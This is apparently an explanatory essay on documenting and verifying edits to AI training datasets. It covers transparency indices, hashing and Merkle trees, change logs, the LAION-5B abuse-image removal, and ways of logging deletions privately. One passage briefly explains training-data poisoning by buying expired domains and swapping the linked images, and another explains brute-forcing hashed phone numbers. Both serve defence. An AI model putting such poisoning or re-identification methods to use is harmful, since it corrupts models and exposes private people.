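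The first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored companies that train large models on 100 yes-or-no indicators. One indicator was for a change log, but it covered only changes to the model. To earn the point, a company had to describe each change clearly enough for a technical reader.

Ten other indicators in that edition covered data, including how developers chose and modified their sources and how they filtered out harmful content. None required a change log for the dataset. A company could therefore score the point for logging every update to its model without recording how the training data had changed between updates. The ten companies averaged 20% on the data indicators.

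*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) revised the 2023 indicators. Three now cover which data processing methods the developer used, what each was for, and how the developer carried it out. Another covers whether outsiders could replicate the data from its description. These indicators cover edits better than the 2023 ones did, but the change log indicator still applies only to the model.

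The 13 companies scored an average of 41 out of 100. They did worst on the indicators for the resources behind a model, meeting an average of 9.2 out of 34. Mistral and Midjourney met none of the 34, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI met at most three each. These indicators also cover computing power, energy and cost, so a low score doesn't only reflect how well a company documents its data. IBM met all 34, which suggests the others could disclose much more if they chose to.

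The average for the whole index had been 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has declined. Some of the fall may come from the new scoring, since 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only 9 were unchanged. Cases where a company stopped disclosing something it had disclosed before are better evidence of a decline. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

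### Is documentation worth the effort?

Many public datasets come from volunteers, students or small research groups, who may get no credit for documentation. They can fairly object that a long form takes time away from improving the data and that few people will read it. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues cite an estimate that creating a template for a FactSheet, another type of documentation form, takes between six and 24 hours. Finding the answers also takes time. To answer a datasheet's question about how much data collectors earned, for instance, a researcher may have to contact another department. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* adds that standard forms could make publishing harder for inexperienced or poorly funded researchers.

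There is also less evidence that documentation helps than its supporters suggest. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues found that most people who proposed a form or tool offered little evidence that it made datasets more transparent. In 30 of the 51 proposals, the designers did not mention involving the intended users.

Researchers who wrote a datasheet for BookCorpus, a collection of books used to train language models, discovered several thousand duplicates. One Healthsheet interviewee thought that a single place for documentation would save teams from answering the same questions "over and over and over". These cases are encouraging, but they don't show how often people read a typical dataset card. The interviews do suggest that researchers want information about changes and have trouble getting it.

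The objection that documentation takes too much work is strongest against long forms that require ethical judgement, such as deciding who might find the data upsetting. It is weaker against a short record of an edit, because the person who runs a filter already knows the rule and can have the software count what it removed. A volunteer who corrects ten labels by hand can describe the change in one sentence.

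Software can do more of this documentation. Of the 51 proposals in the review, 25 rely on people to write everything, 17 combine human and automated work, and 9 are almost fully automated. One tool analyses a new document in about a minute. However, a tool that reads existing descriptions of a dataset can't recover an edit that nobody wrote down. An editing script that saves the record when it changes the data is more reliable.

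Gebru and colleagues advise against automating datasheets because they want the questions to make people think about their choices. That is a good reason for a person to explain in writing why they made an edit, but a script can still count the deleted files.

People are also more likely to fill in forms when somebody requires them. Some governments now require summaries of training data. Apart from governments, conferences and hosting sites are in the best position to require documentation. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) reports that the datasets track at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, adopted the guidelines in *Datasheets for Datasets*. In 2025 the track also began requiring a Croissant file with each new dataset. Most authors can meet this requirement quickly because Hugging Face and some other hosting sites generate a basic file automatically.

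Documentation requirements don't guarantee good answers. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues cite a study that found the completeness of documentation in the NeurIPS track varied widely. Automatically generated Croissant files are also weakest on edits, because a hosting site can extract column names from the uploaded data but can't detect which rows the author deleted before uploading it. A conference could ask authors who submit an edited dataset a few precise questions, such as which parent version they used and how many items they removed or rewrote. Reviewers would still have to read the answers, since software can detect an empty field but would probably accept a vague answer such as "light cleaning".

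## Identifying versions with hashes, manifests and difference files

A completed form describes the dataset that its publisher had at the time. Someone who downloaded the files two years ago, or got them from a colleague, needs to know whether the form describes their copy. They can check this with hashes, but not with file names or row counts.

### Hashing a file

A hash function is a fixed calculation that turns a file of any size into a short number. A common choice is SHA-256, which produces 32 bytes, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Capitalizing one letter changes the whole hash, and nobody can predict the new one without doing the calculation.

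A publisher computes the hash of a file and posts it. A user runs the same function on their own copy and compares the two results. If they match, the user has the same file, byte for byte. Two different files could have the same hash, but with a 256-bit hash the chance of this happening by accident among *n* documents is only about *n*²/2²⁵⁷. For a billion documents, that is roughly 4 in 10⁶⁰. Forgery is a danger with the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, because researchers have constructed pairs of different files with the same hash for both.

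A mismatch is harder to interpret because the hash depends on every byte. It changes if somebody compresses the file differently, sorts the rows in another order or saves the text with another kind of line break. A publisher can avoid some false alarms by tidying the text in a standard way before hashing it, for example by reducing every run of spaces and line breaks to one space. But the hash will then stay the same after any edit that the tidying erases, such as the removal of line breaks from a poem. Users also need the exact tidying rule to reproduce the hash.

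### Listing hashes in a manifest

With a single hash for the whole dataset, a user can discover that two copies differ but not where. A manifest solves this by listing each item with its own hash. Software can then compare the manifests of two versions and produce a difference file, as in this invented example with shortened hashes:

| Item | Hash in version 1 | Hash in version 2 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
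| news-001 | 8f3a | 8f3a | Identical |
| news-002 | 41c7 | b20e | Altered |
| news-003 | e95d | none | Removed |
| news-004 | none | 7a16 | Added |

The comparison depends on stable item names. If the publisher deletes news-001 and renumbers the rest, every remaining item will appear to have changed. Software can match items by hash instead of by name, but an altered item will then appear as one removal and one addition.

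Researchers can also compare copies without help from the publisher. A manifest is a file, so a research group can hash it and print the 64-character hash in a paper. If the papers that used modified versions of the "vehicle" dataset had included these hashes, readers could tell which of them used the same data.

### Combining hashes in a Merkle tree

Manifests become unwieldy for very large corpora. A list of 32-byte hashes for about a billion documents takes up 34 gigabytes, and a user has to download all of it to check one document against the hash of the list. A Merkle tree avoids the full download by combining the hashes in pairs.

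For a corpus of four documents, A, B, C and D, the publisher builds the tree in three steps:

1. Hash each document separately.
2. Join hash A to hash B and hash the result, which gives hash AB. Do the same with C and D to get hash CD.
3. Join hash AB to hash CD and hash the result. This last hash is the root, and it depends on all four documents.

If somebody then edits document C, the hashes marked with an asterisk change:

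```
                 root*
               /       \
         hash AB       hash CD*
         /    \         /    \
    hash A  hash B  hash C*  hash D
       |       |       |        |
       A       B       C*       D
```

Hashes A, B, D and AB stay the same, which lets two people with different copies find the edit quickly. Their root hashes differ, so they compare the next level down. Hash AB matches, so documents A and B are the same in both copies. Hash CD doesn't match, and one more comparison shows that the edit is in document C.

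The tree also allows a short proof that a document belongs to a version. A user who has document C and a root they trust can compute hash C and ask the publisher for hash D and hash AB. With those two hashes they can compute hash CD and then the root, and check that it matches the one they trust. Each doubling of the corpus adds one hash to the proof. A tree of 30 levels covers 2³⁰ documents, about 1.07 billion, and the proof for any of them is 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes.

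If the publisher removes document A and closes the gap, B moves into A's place and C pairs with B, so nearly every hash above the bottom level of the tree changes even though the other three documents stay the same. The publisher can prevent this by putting a standard marker in A's place.

### Version numbers, commits, persistent identifiers and tombstones

Most users never see a hash and rely on more familiar labels, each of which has a weakness.

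A version number such as 2.1.0 shows the order of releases and often indicates roughly how large a change was. But people assign these numbers by hand, so a publisher can replace a file without changing the number, as some AI companies did with their safety frameworks.

Many dataset publishers, including those on Hugging Face, keep their files in Git, a program that records successive states of a folder as commits. Git computes each commit's identifier by hashing together a fingerprint of all the files, the previous commit's identifier, the editor's name, the date and a short message. Changing a file or an earlier commit therefore changes the identifier. However, a user who doesn't name a commit when downloading normally gets the latest state. The owner can also rewrite the history or delete the repository, after which the old identifier no longer retrieves the data. Git doesn't check the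 name, date or message, so a commit that removes 10,000 documents can have the message "update".

A persistent identifier is a registered link that should keep working when a dataset moves to another web address. The best-known kind is the DOI. Zenodo, a public research archive, gives each release its own DOI and the whole project another, which always leads to the newest release. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026), a study of programs that try to detect machine-written Russian text, prints both kinds of DOI. A paper that prints only the project's DOI will send readers to the newest release, which its author may never have used. Even a release's DOI is only a link. The archive's rules determine whether the files behind it stay the same, and the files may disappear.

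When that happens, a good archive leaves a tombstone, a page that confirms the data existed and gives the reason for its removal, such as Hugging Face's notice on the Books3 page. A tombstone lets users tell a withdrawal from a broken link, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone kept the data. Unless it includes a hash, it also doesn't help someone with an old copy check whether that copy is the withdrawn version.

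Publishers can make up for these weaknesses by combining several identifiers. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a public database of 131 AI projects that involved affected communities in their design or oversight. The live database changes as people send corrections, but the paper takes its figures from a frozen release, which Mushkani archived with a manifest. A log records the reason for each edit and, when available, the name of the person who made it.

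### A change log that readers can check

Kirichenko's small corpus has an unusually thorough change log. The corpus originally had 1,079 machine-written documents and 837 human-written documents published before 2022. In July 2026, Kirichenko found that some human-written documents repeated whole sentences, mostly because software had extracted the text badly. Removing the repeats left 34 documents below the corpus's 700-word minimum, so Kirichenko dropped them.

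| | Documents |
| --- | --- |
| Earlier version | 1,916 |
| Removed | 34 |
| Altered | 68 |
| Identical, byte for byte | 1,814 |
| New version | 1,882 |

A reader can check these figures in several ways:

- Taking the removed documents from the earlier total gives the new total: 1,916 − 34 = 1,882.
- The altered and identical documents also add up to the new total: 68 + 1,814 = 1,882.
- News fell from 180 documents to 152, and articles about search engine optimisation fell from 237 to 231. Those losses of 28 and 6 account for all 34 removals, and the other three human-written genres lost none.
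- The new version has 1,079 machine-written and 803 human-written documents, which again makes 1,882.

Kirichenko reports correcting 103 documents, but the removed and altered documents total only 102. One correction may have left its document unchanged. The gap is too small to matter here, and readers can see it only because Kirichenko published several overlapping counts.

A log can be wrong even if its totals add up. If 70 documents had changed and 1,812 had not, the total would still be 1,882. A reader needs the hashes of every document in both versions to confirm that 68 changed. Kirichenko's software compared these hashes. It also compared 114,282 stored measurements of the 1,814 unchanged documents with their earlier values and found no differences.

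The correction also exposed a common mistake, which is to save results under a document's name alone. Kirichenko's software had saved its grammatical analysis of each document this way, and the 68 altered documents kept their old names, so it would have reused the analyses of the old text. Kirichenko fixed this by storing each analysis under the document's name and the hash of its text.

The correction changed one of the study's main results even though it altered none of the texts being compared. The average difference in score between two groups of machine-written texts went from 1.91 to 1.77 points on a 100-point scale. The scoring ranks documents against others in the corpus, so changing some of them can shift the scores of the rest. A user who checked only that the hashes of the documents they cared about were the same would not have expected this.

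### Datasets that contain only links

Kirichenko had no right to republish many of the human-written texts. For each of these, the public release gives a web address, access date and hash, which Kirichenko considers enough to reproduce the measurements. Many larger datasets also provide links instead of content, usually for copyright reasons. LAION-5B, for example, provides links to images.

The content behind a link can change or vanish after the dataset maker indexes it. A user who downloads the page later can hash the text and compare the result with the stored hash. If the hashes match, the text is the same as when the dataset maker collected it.

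Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in practice with *RefinedGAW*, an index of 122 million documents from the websites of German universities and similar institutions, collected in 26 crawls between 2012 and 2025. For copyright reasons, the public release has addresses, dates and descriptions but no text. Each document's identifier is a hash of its extracted text. The researchers also released a program that downloads a document from its original address, extracts the text by the original method and compares the hashes.

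On August 3, 2026, they tried to recover 10,000 web pages and 10,000 PDFs from the index. Half of each sample came from the top tenth of documents by an automatic quality score. After weighting to represent the whole index, the results were roughly as follows:

| Result | Web pages | PDFs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program downloaded the document | 36% | 40% |
| Program extracted text from it | 29% | 40% |
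| New text closely resembled the old text | 9% | 25% |
| New text was identical to the old text | 5% | 8% |

The program could download far fewer of the older documents. It retrieved 75% of web pages from the June 2025 crawl but only 19% of those from February 2013. Not all the missing pages had been taken down, since about a fifth of all the web pages were on sites whose robots.txt file now blocks the program.

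A mismatch doesn't always mean that the source has changed in a way that matters, since a new date in a page's footer is enough to cause one. Even an unchanged PDF can cause a mismatch, because RefinedGAW reads PDFs with a neural network whose output can vary with the hardware. More than half of the downloaded PDFs were byte-for-byte identical to the archived files, but only 36% of these produced the same text as before. For the other 64%, a user who compared only text hashes would wrongly conclude that the document had changed. Comparing hashes of the original PDF files as well would show that it hadn't.

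Users of a link-only dataset must therefore either discard pages that don't match exactly or train on text that the dataset maker never saw. With RefinedGAW, requiring exact matches means discarding about six of every seven web pages they manage to download. Some of the mismatched text could be hostile, since anyone can register a domain name that a previous owner has given up and put new content at the old addresses. A sensible compromise is to accept pages that closely resemble the original, but measuring the resemblance requires the original text, which isn't in the public index and can't be recovered from the hashes. Idahl and colleagues may give named researchers temporary access to the full text for non-commercial replication.

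This also weakens Kirichenko's assurance that readers can reproduce the measurements from links, which holds only for pages that still have the same text. Kirichenko did publish the measurements, so readers can still repeat every later step of the analysis.

### What a hash can't show

A hash mismatch looks the same whether somebody corrected a comma or reversed the meaning of a law. With only old hashes of the federal health datasets, Freilich and Kesselheim would have known that something had changed, but not what or why.

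A matching hash doesn't mean the data is right. After Kirichenko's correction, 17 documents still had many repeated sentences. Kirichenko read them and judged that 10 still had extraction errors. Anyone who downloads those documents and checks their hashes will still get a match.

Hashes can't reveal an edit made before the first hash was published. If the Department of Veterans Affairs began publishing hashes today, the hash of its 2021 table would match the edited version and give no sign of the earlier one. The date of the first public hash is therefore worth recording.

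Even a hash from the right date is only useful if nobody can replace it unnoticed. A publisher who posts the hash next to the file can swap both at once. Users are better protected if other people keep copies of the hash, for example in printed papers, library records or an independent archive. Publishing the hash of every item can reveal private data, because outsiders can work out a short value, such as a phone number, by hashing every possibility until one matches.

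A hash doesn't prove that anyone used the data. A developer could publish the hash of one corpus and train a model on another.

### Linking edited records to their sources

The hash of an edited record has nothing in common with the hash of the original, so hashes alone can't connect the two. This matters when an author asks for their work to be removed, since somebody has to find every record that came from it, including the edited ones.

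Xue (2026), in *OriginBlame*, presents software that stores a record's hash when a dataset maker writes the record to a file. The software links the record to its source, and the source to its authors and licence. It copies authorship information from a place that already has it, such as Wikipedia's edit history, rather than working out who wrote a text, and keeps that information through later processing. If an author withdraws, the dataset maker can list every record linked to that person.

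In a test on 10,000 pages of Chinese Wikipedia, one contributor had worked on 99. Deleting the whole dataset would have removed 101 times as much as deleting the records for those 99 pages, but that is a weak comparison. Xue acknowledges that deleting whole page files would have worked just as well in this test, because each record came from a single page.

Editing a record after OriginBlame has stored its hash breaks the link between the record and its sources. The software tries to restore such links in two passes. In the first, it looks up the hash of every line in the edited file to find unchanged lines. In the second, it turns each remaining line into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for an old line with a very similar list. If it finds one, it assigns the old line's sources to the edited line. It flags any line still unmatched as new.

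To test this, Xue used a script to edit 10% of the lines in a dataset, delete 5% and add 5% new ones:

| Lines in the dataset | Matched by hash | Matched by meaning | Flagged as new | Recovery rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 865 | 103 | 37 | 96.3% |
| 10,000 | 8,479 | 1,294 | 192 | 98.1% |
| 100,000 | 84,821 | 13,222 | 1,827 | 98.2% |

These rates probably overstate how well the method works. In the largest test, the script edited about 10,000 lines, but the software matched 13,222 by meaning. At least 3,000 of those matches must have involved other lines, presumably new ones that the software linked to old sources. The software also flagged only 1,827 lines as new, although the script had added about 5,000. Every restored link raises the recovery rate, even if it leads to the wrong source. This may be why the rate is higher for larger datasets, where a new line is more likely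 to resemble an old one by chance.

If the software links a new line to the wrong author and that author later withdraws, the dataset maker will delete somebody else's text. The safest use of the second pass is to suggest matches for a person to confirm.

OriginBlame slowed the preparation of Wikipedia text by 1% to 19%, depending on the processing software and the amount of text. A larger obstacle is that dataset makers have to install it before they start, because it can't add sources to a finished dataset. It also stores only the link between a source and the final record, not the steps in between. A dataset maker could use it to find all the records from one website but would still need a change log to learn which of them had been rewritten.

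### Working out what somebody changed

If nobody kept a log, a user with both versions can try to reconstruct the edit. *Explaining Dataset Changes for Semantic Data Versioning with Explain-Da-V* (Shraga and Miller, 2023) describes an early program that does this for tables. The user supplies two tables, one derived from the other, and specifies which rows and columns correspond. Explain-Da-V then searches for operations that would turn the first table into the second.

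In one of the paper's examples, the second version of a table of films is missing one film and has several new columns. The program can work out that the missing row had a blank value, that one new column gives the running time in hours instead of minutes, and that another gives the length of each title. Shraga and Miller tested the program on 342 versions of five datasets, with 1,702 changes in total, and report that it produced better explanations than earlier methods.

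Several explanations can fit the same change. In another version of the film table, a new column contains each film's rating divided by 33.4, which is the sum of all the ratings. "Divide by 33.4" and "divide by the sum of the ratings" both reproduce the column, but only the second would be right for a different list of films. Shraga and Miller therefore also test explanations on a second pair of tables with the same edits, when one is available, and prefer ones that are short and easy to follow.

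The Explain-Da-V paper acknowledges that no program can recover the editor's intention. A film's row with a blank value may have been removed because of the blank or because the film's distributor complained. Explain-Da-V also focuses on the values in a table and relies on the user to match the columns, so it would find nothing to explain if a publisher had only renamed a column from "gender" to "sex".

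## Recording a removal without republishing what was removed

A difference file shows readers exactly which items a publisher removed. This is useful when the items were duplicates, but harmful when they were private messages, links to illegal images or instructions for making a weapon, because anyone with an old copy of the dataset can use an exact log of the removals to find them.

Even if the publisher keeps no log, anyone who has both versions of the dataset can compare them and list what was removed, as with a filtered corpus. The publisher therefore has to consider what that comparison will reveal as well as what to write in the log.

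### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

LAION-5B is an index of more than 5.8 billion images on the public web, compiled by the nonprofit LAION. Each entry has a link to an image, a caption and some metadata, but not the image itself. Developers who want to train a model download the images from the links. Early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of the dataset.

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), Thiel, of the Stanford Internet Observatory, checked the index for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). US law bars most researchers from viewing such images, so he sent links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image and compares its fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Stanford then passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff are allowed to view them. The study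 found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023).

LAION took the dataset offline on December 19, 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. In its notice, LAION (2023) called the withdrawal temporary. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that European law required the abuse data to be deleted immediately.

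Thiel had first hoped to find the links and have them deleted. In an interview that December, published in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, he told Hendrix (2023) why this was harder than it sounded. LAION's files were in Git repositories, so deleting the links would create a public entry listing exactly those links, which Thiel called a "roadmap to the material itself". *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of another large image dataset, similarly warns that a cleaned release could help people with old copies find the illegal images quickly.

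### Who should have heard first

LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the report from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known about the links for weeks or months. Security researchers normally tell the responsible organisation first, so that it can fix the problem before the public hears of it. Thiel confirmed to 404 Media that he had not contacted LAION before the release, and said he didn't intend the study as "some kind of gotcha".

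Earlier private reports had little effect. The person who first alerted Stanford said they had been unable to get anyone to act. In August 2022, somebody reported a suspicious entry on Hugging Face. Seven months later, a LAION engineer replied that the link was dead but that they had removed it anyway.

Given this history, Stanford might have doubted that a private warning would work, but it could still have given LAION a short deadline. Thiel's team began work in about September 2023, and LAION withdrew the dataset as soon as it heard, so an earlier warning would probably have prevented some downloads.

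### Matching hashes without opening links

Child protection organisations keep hashes of the abuse images their analysts have identified. To clean the dataset, LAION compared these with its stored hashes of the images in its index and deleted any entry that matched. Nobody at LAION had to open a link or look at an image.

LAION had these hashes because of an unrelated security problem. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, showed that an attacker could buy expired web domains and swap the images a dataset links to. The researchers recommended storing a hash of each original image as a safeguard. LAION computed its hashes in early 2023. Without them, it would have had to download the images again, including the illegal ones, and could not have checked any that had gone offline. About 30% of the links Thiel's team checked were already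 dead.

Exact hashes miss altered copies, however. Carlini and colleagues found 2.9 million images from an older dataset still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A resized abuse image could therefore have stayed in LAION's index, as could any abuse image that analysts had not yet identified.

### What LAION published

LAION reissued the dataset as Re-LAION-5B on August 30, 2024, with a dated account of the matching:

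| Source of the hashes | Dates in 2024 | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet Watch Foundation, a UK charity | February 22 and March 26 | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | March 20 | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Thiel, at Stanford | April 24 | 3,114 | 1,714 |

On May 30, Human Rights Watch also sent 399 links to images that might reveal private information about children but were not abuse images. LAION could confirm this for only some of them, but removed every entry that matched the list.

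LAION reports removing 2,236 links through hash matching. The three sources add up to 2,861, which is 625 more, and LAION doesn't explain the difference. Overlap is probably the reason, since LAION mentions that Stanford's report used the same Canadian data. If overlap accounts for the whole gap, between 607 and 625 entries matched both the Canadian and the Stanford lists, which is plausible. LAION could have settled the question by publishing the number of entries that matched more than one list.

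A bigger gap, unrelated to the illegal links, is in the count of removed entries. LAION says it removed about 65 million entries for the main release, but the original had 5.85 billion entries and the new version has 5.53 billion, about 320 million fewer. LAION gives the same percentage, 1.121%, for a two-billion-entry part and for the whole dataset, so it may have estimated the 65 million from a partial count. It may also have dropped entries whose images had disappeared before it could hash them. Researchers can't tell from the announcement how the two versions differ.

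LAION also overstates its case when it calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on links to potential abuse images known to its partners. The matching relied almost entirely on exact image hashes, so it could have missed altered copies of known images. LAION uses the same figure to dismiss estimates of many thousands of links, but the matching could not detect unknown images at all. Stanford's report describes its own total as a significant undercount, and Thiel guessed that the true number could be two to five times what he found.

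The record is still much better than most of those described so far. It gives dates, sources, methods and counts without identifying any links, and a reader can check the arithmetic closely enough to find the gaps.

### Hiding sensitive removals among others

LAION removed far more than the illegal links, so comparing the old and new releases does not show which links were illegal. The main release also leaves out millions of entries that LAION's automatic filters had flagged, and a second version, called "research-safe", leaves out most adult content too.

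LAION tells people with old copies to compare them with the new index and delete every entry missing from it, rather than publishing a list of the removals. This comparison produces a padded difference file, which mixes the sensitive items with many more neutral ones. With 65 million removals, the 2,236 sensitive links would be about one entry in 29,000. People can clean an old copy this way without learning which links were illegal.

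The padding protects the sensitive links only if nobody can tell them apart from the neutral entries, even if there are millions of those. *Deceptive Deletions for Protecting Withdrawn Posts on Social Platforms* (2020) studies the same problem on Twitter, where people hunt for posts that others have deleted because a deletion suggests something embarrassing. The paper models a contest between an attacker, who trains a classifier to pick out the damaging deletions, and a defender, who adds decoy deletions to fool it. In tests, a strong defender could beat a strong attacker, but the defender has to choose decoys that resemble the damaging deletions.

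LAION says its difference file is safe, but it reports no test of whether someone could separate the two groups. A publisher in this position could ask a child protection organisation to attempt the separation privately before the release. The publisher could then announce that the test took place, but not describe the methods.

Padding also removes harmless data. A researcher who compares the two versions of LAION's dataset can see which entries are missing but not why each was removed, and most of them were legal. That dataset was large enough to remain useful after losing 1% of its entries. In a collection of half a million emails, hiding three private messages among 30,000 decoys would remove 6% of the corpus.

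Taking the material down at its source makes any log less dangerous. The Stanford Internet Observatory reported the links to child protection organisations for this reason, according to its *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. But an exact list would still help someone who had downloaded the images before the links stopped working.

### Hashing private details

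Logging a hash of a removed item instead of the item itself can still reveal the item if it is short or predictable, because outsiders can hash guesses until one matches. A ten-digit phone number, for example, has only 10 billion possible values.

Trying every possible value takes very little time. In *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers*, Hagen, Weinert and colleagues went through all of the world's roughly 118 billion possible mobile numbers in less than 150 seconds on a consumer graphics card. At that speed, 10 billion numbers would take about 13 seconds. Names are even easier, since Australia has fewer than 400,000 surnames in use, according to *Options for encoding names for data linking* (2018), and trying them all takes seconds. In July 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission told companies not to "act or claim as if hashing personal information renders it anonymized", as quoted in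 DLA Piper's *FTC reiterates that hashed and pseudonymized data is still identifiable data* (2024).

A keyed hash prevents this kind of guessing. The publisher combines the phone number with a long secret value before hashing it, so an outsider would have to guess the secret too. *MAC Address Anonymization for Crowd Counting* (2020) calculates that a million graphics cards would need more than 10⁵³ years to try every possible 256-bit secret. The secret has to stay out of the log, because anyone who knows it can find the phone number by trying all 10 billion possibilities.

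The public can't check what a keyed hash stands for, though, and the person who asked for the removal has to rely on the publisher to confirm that the entry is theirs. The publisher can let that person check for themselves by using a different secret for each entry and giving them the one for theirs. They can then compute the hash and find their entry in the log, while nobody else can. This proves that the publisher logged the request, but not that it deleted the number.

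Nobody can guess the full text of a long document such as an email, but someone with an old copy of the dataset can hash every email in it and see which hashes appear in the log. Plain hashes therefore help people who want to misuse the removed items find them as easily as they help honest users update their copies. That may be acceptable for a newspaper article that is still on the newspaper's own site, but not for a private message.

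### Sealed logs

A publisher can also keep the exact log private and let a trusted outsider inspect it. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) sketches such a system for databases of known abuse images. The database's keepers publish the root hash of a Merkle tree built from the images. Every query is tied to that root and fails if the contents have changed. Outside auditors check that the database contains only abuse images.

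The same idea would work for a log of removals. The publisher would list every removed item and the reason, publish the list's root hash, and show the list to an auditor. The auditor could compare the old and new versions of the dataset to confirm that the list is complete and the reasons are accurate. If the publisher later altered an entry, the list would no longer match the published root.

Few people could legally audit a log of links to abuse images. The proposal acknowledges legal barriers to audits but describes them as fairly easy to overcome. 404 Media reports that the Internet Watch Foundation has an agreement with UK prosecutors that lets it view and keep such material, and that two Purdue University researchers have law enforcement status. A data protection authority or a university ethics board could audit removals of private emails. A sealed log creates a new risk, because a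 single leak would expose everything in it. If the publisher has promised to erase a text, it should keep only an item number and a keyed hash.

A publisher could also let people query the sealed list without seeing it. *Outside Looking In* (2022) describes a proposal for checking whether an encrypted image matches known unwanted material without learning anything else about it. But even a private matching system has to tell some users whether an item matches, so someone with an old copy of a dataset could submit every item in it and note the matches. Hagen and colleagues point out the same flaw in private matching for phone contacts. The publisher's service would have to vet its users and limit their queries.

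### Tombstones and redirected pages

A tombstone notice suits the withdrawal of a whole dataset or a single item. Hugging Face left one where a third party had posted what appeared to be the original LAION data. In it, Hugging Face explains that the dataset is out of date and has legal issues, and links to the new version, without indicating which entries were illegal.

The Hugging Face page for the English part of LAION's research-safe version is less helpful. It has no dataset card, and it lists 33 models as trained on the dataset. At least three of these, from the IDEFICS family, were last updated in October 2023, more than ten months before LAION announced Re-LAION-5B, so they can't have been trained on it. Hugging Face probably redirected the old dataset's address to the new page and carried over the list of models. A reader would wrongly conclude that these models were trained on the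 cleaned data. A tombstone at the old address would have kept the two versions' model lists separate.

### Withdrawing models trained on the old version

Thiel thought most of the harm came from the models rather than the dataset. His report recommended that platforms stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early version, unless someone had added safety measures. But many people already had the model on their own computers. "We can't take that back," a director at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023). Stability AI, the company most closely associated with Stable Diffusion, replied that another company, Runway, had released version 1.5, and that Stability AI itself hosted only filtered versions.

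Withdrawing a model has precedent. In five cases, the Federal Trade Commission had required companies to delete models they built on improperly obtained data, according to 404 Media. But it is hard to show how much the illegal images affected Stable Diffusion. Stanford's report says they probably had some influence, especially when the same image appeared repeatedly, but not necessarily a drastic one. The model could also combine what it had learned from legal adult images and ordinary pictures of children. The best argument for withdrawing it is therefore what people were using it to make, which would be a reason even if none of the training images had been illegal.

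Runway removed its version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on August 29, 2024, the day before LAION announced the cleaned dataset. A researcher had asked the company days earlier why the model was still available. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. Like Microsoft's explanation for withdrawing its face dataset, Runway's gave people with existing copies no reason to delete them. Thiel wanted some researchers to keep studying the model, which they could do under restricted access after public sites removed it.

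### Comparing the options

This table compares what three kinds of reader can learn from each record. The misuser has an old copy of the dataset and wants to find the removed items.

| Record | Researcher | Harmed person | Misuser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counts and categories only | How much the publisher removed, and why | That the publisher removed material like theirs, but not whether it removed theirs | Very little, if the categories are broad |
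| Padded difference file | Every missing item, but not the reason for each | Whether an item they can identify is gone | A large pool that includes the sensitive items, or the items themselves if they can separate them |
| Keyed hashes | The number of removals | Whether the log includes their item, if they have the secret or the publisher checks for them | Only the number of removals, unless the secret leaks |
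| Sealed log open to auditors | Whether an auditor found the log complete and accurate | Whether the log includes their item, if an auditor checks for them | Nothing about individual items, unless the log leaks |
| Tombstone | That the data existed, why it is gone and what replaced it | That the publisher withdrew it | That old copies may contain something sensitive |

Counts, keyed hashes and sealed logs protect the removed items only if someone who wants to misuse them can't compare the new version with the old one. If anyone can download the dataset, the publisher also needs to use padding or restrict access. LAION published counts, used padding, and required people to give their affiliation before downloading Re-LAION-5B. Asking for an affiliation won't stop someone determined to misuse the data, but it gives LAION, unlike Common Crawl, some record of whom to notify about the next removal.

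Even a count can reveal too much if the category is narrow. If a log lists one deleted message about an illness from a named person's mailbox, colleagues can learn nearly everything the deletion was meant to hide. The publisher could merge categories or give a range, such as "fewer than ten messages, for privacy". Carnegie Mellon could do this for each mailbox in the Enron emails, which would help researchers judge whether the gaps affect their results. The added risk would be small, since anyone who kept an earlier version can already compare it with the current one.

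## What the law requires developers to disclose

LAION and Carnegie Mellon chose how much to tell users about the data they removed, but California and the European Union now require companies that build AI models to publish summaries of their training data. European data protection law can also require a dataset's publisher to erase personal data and tell others about the erasure. All three laws cover some edits to datasets, but none requires a change log.

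### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, which the governor signed in September 2024, covers developers of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Section 3111 of the state's Civil Code, as FindLaw reproduces it, requires them to post documentation about their training data on their own websites. The first deadline was January 1, 2026, and developers must post again before offering Californians a new system or a substantial modification of an old one. The requirement applies to systems released since January 1, 2022, whether free or paid.

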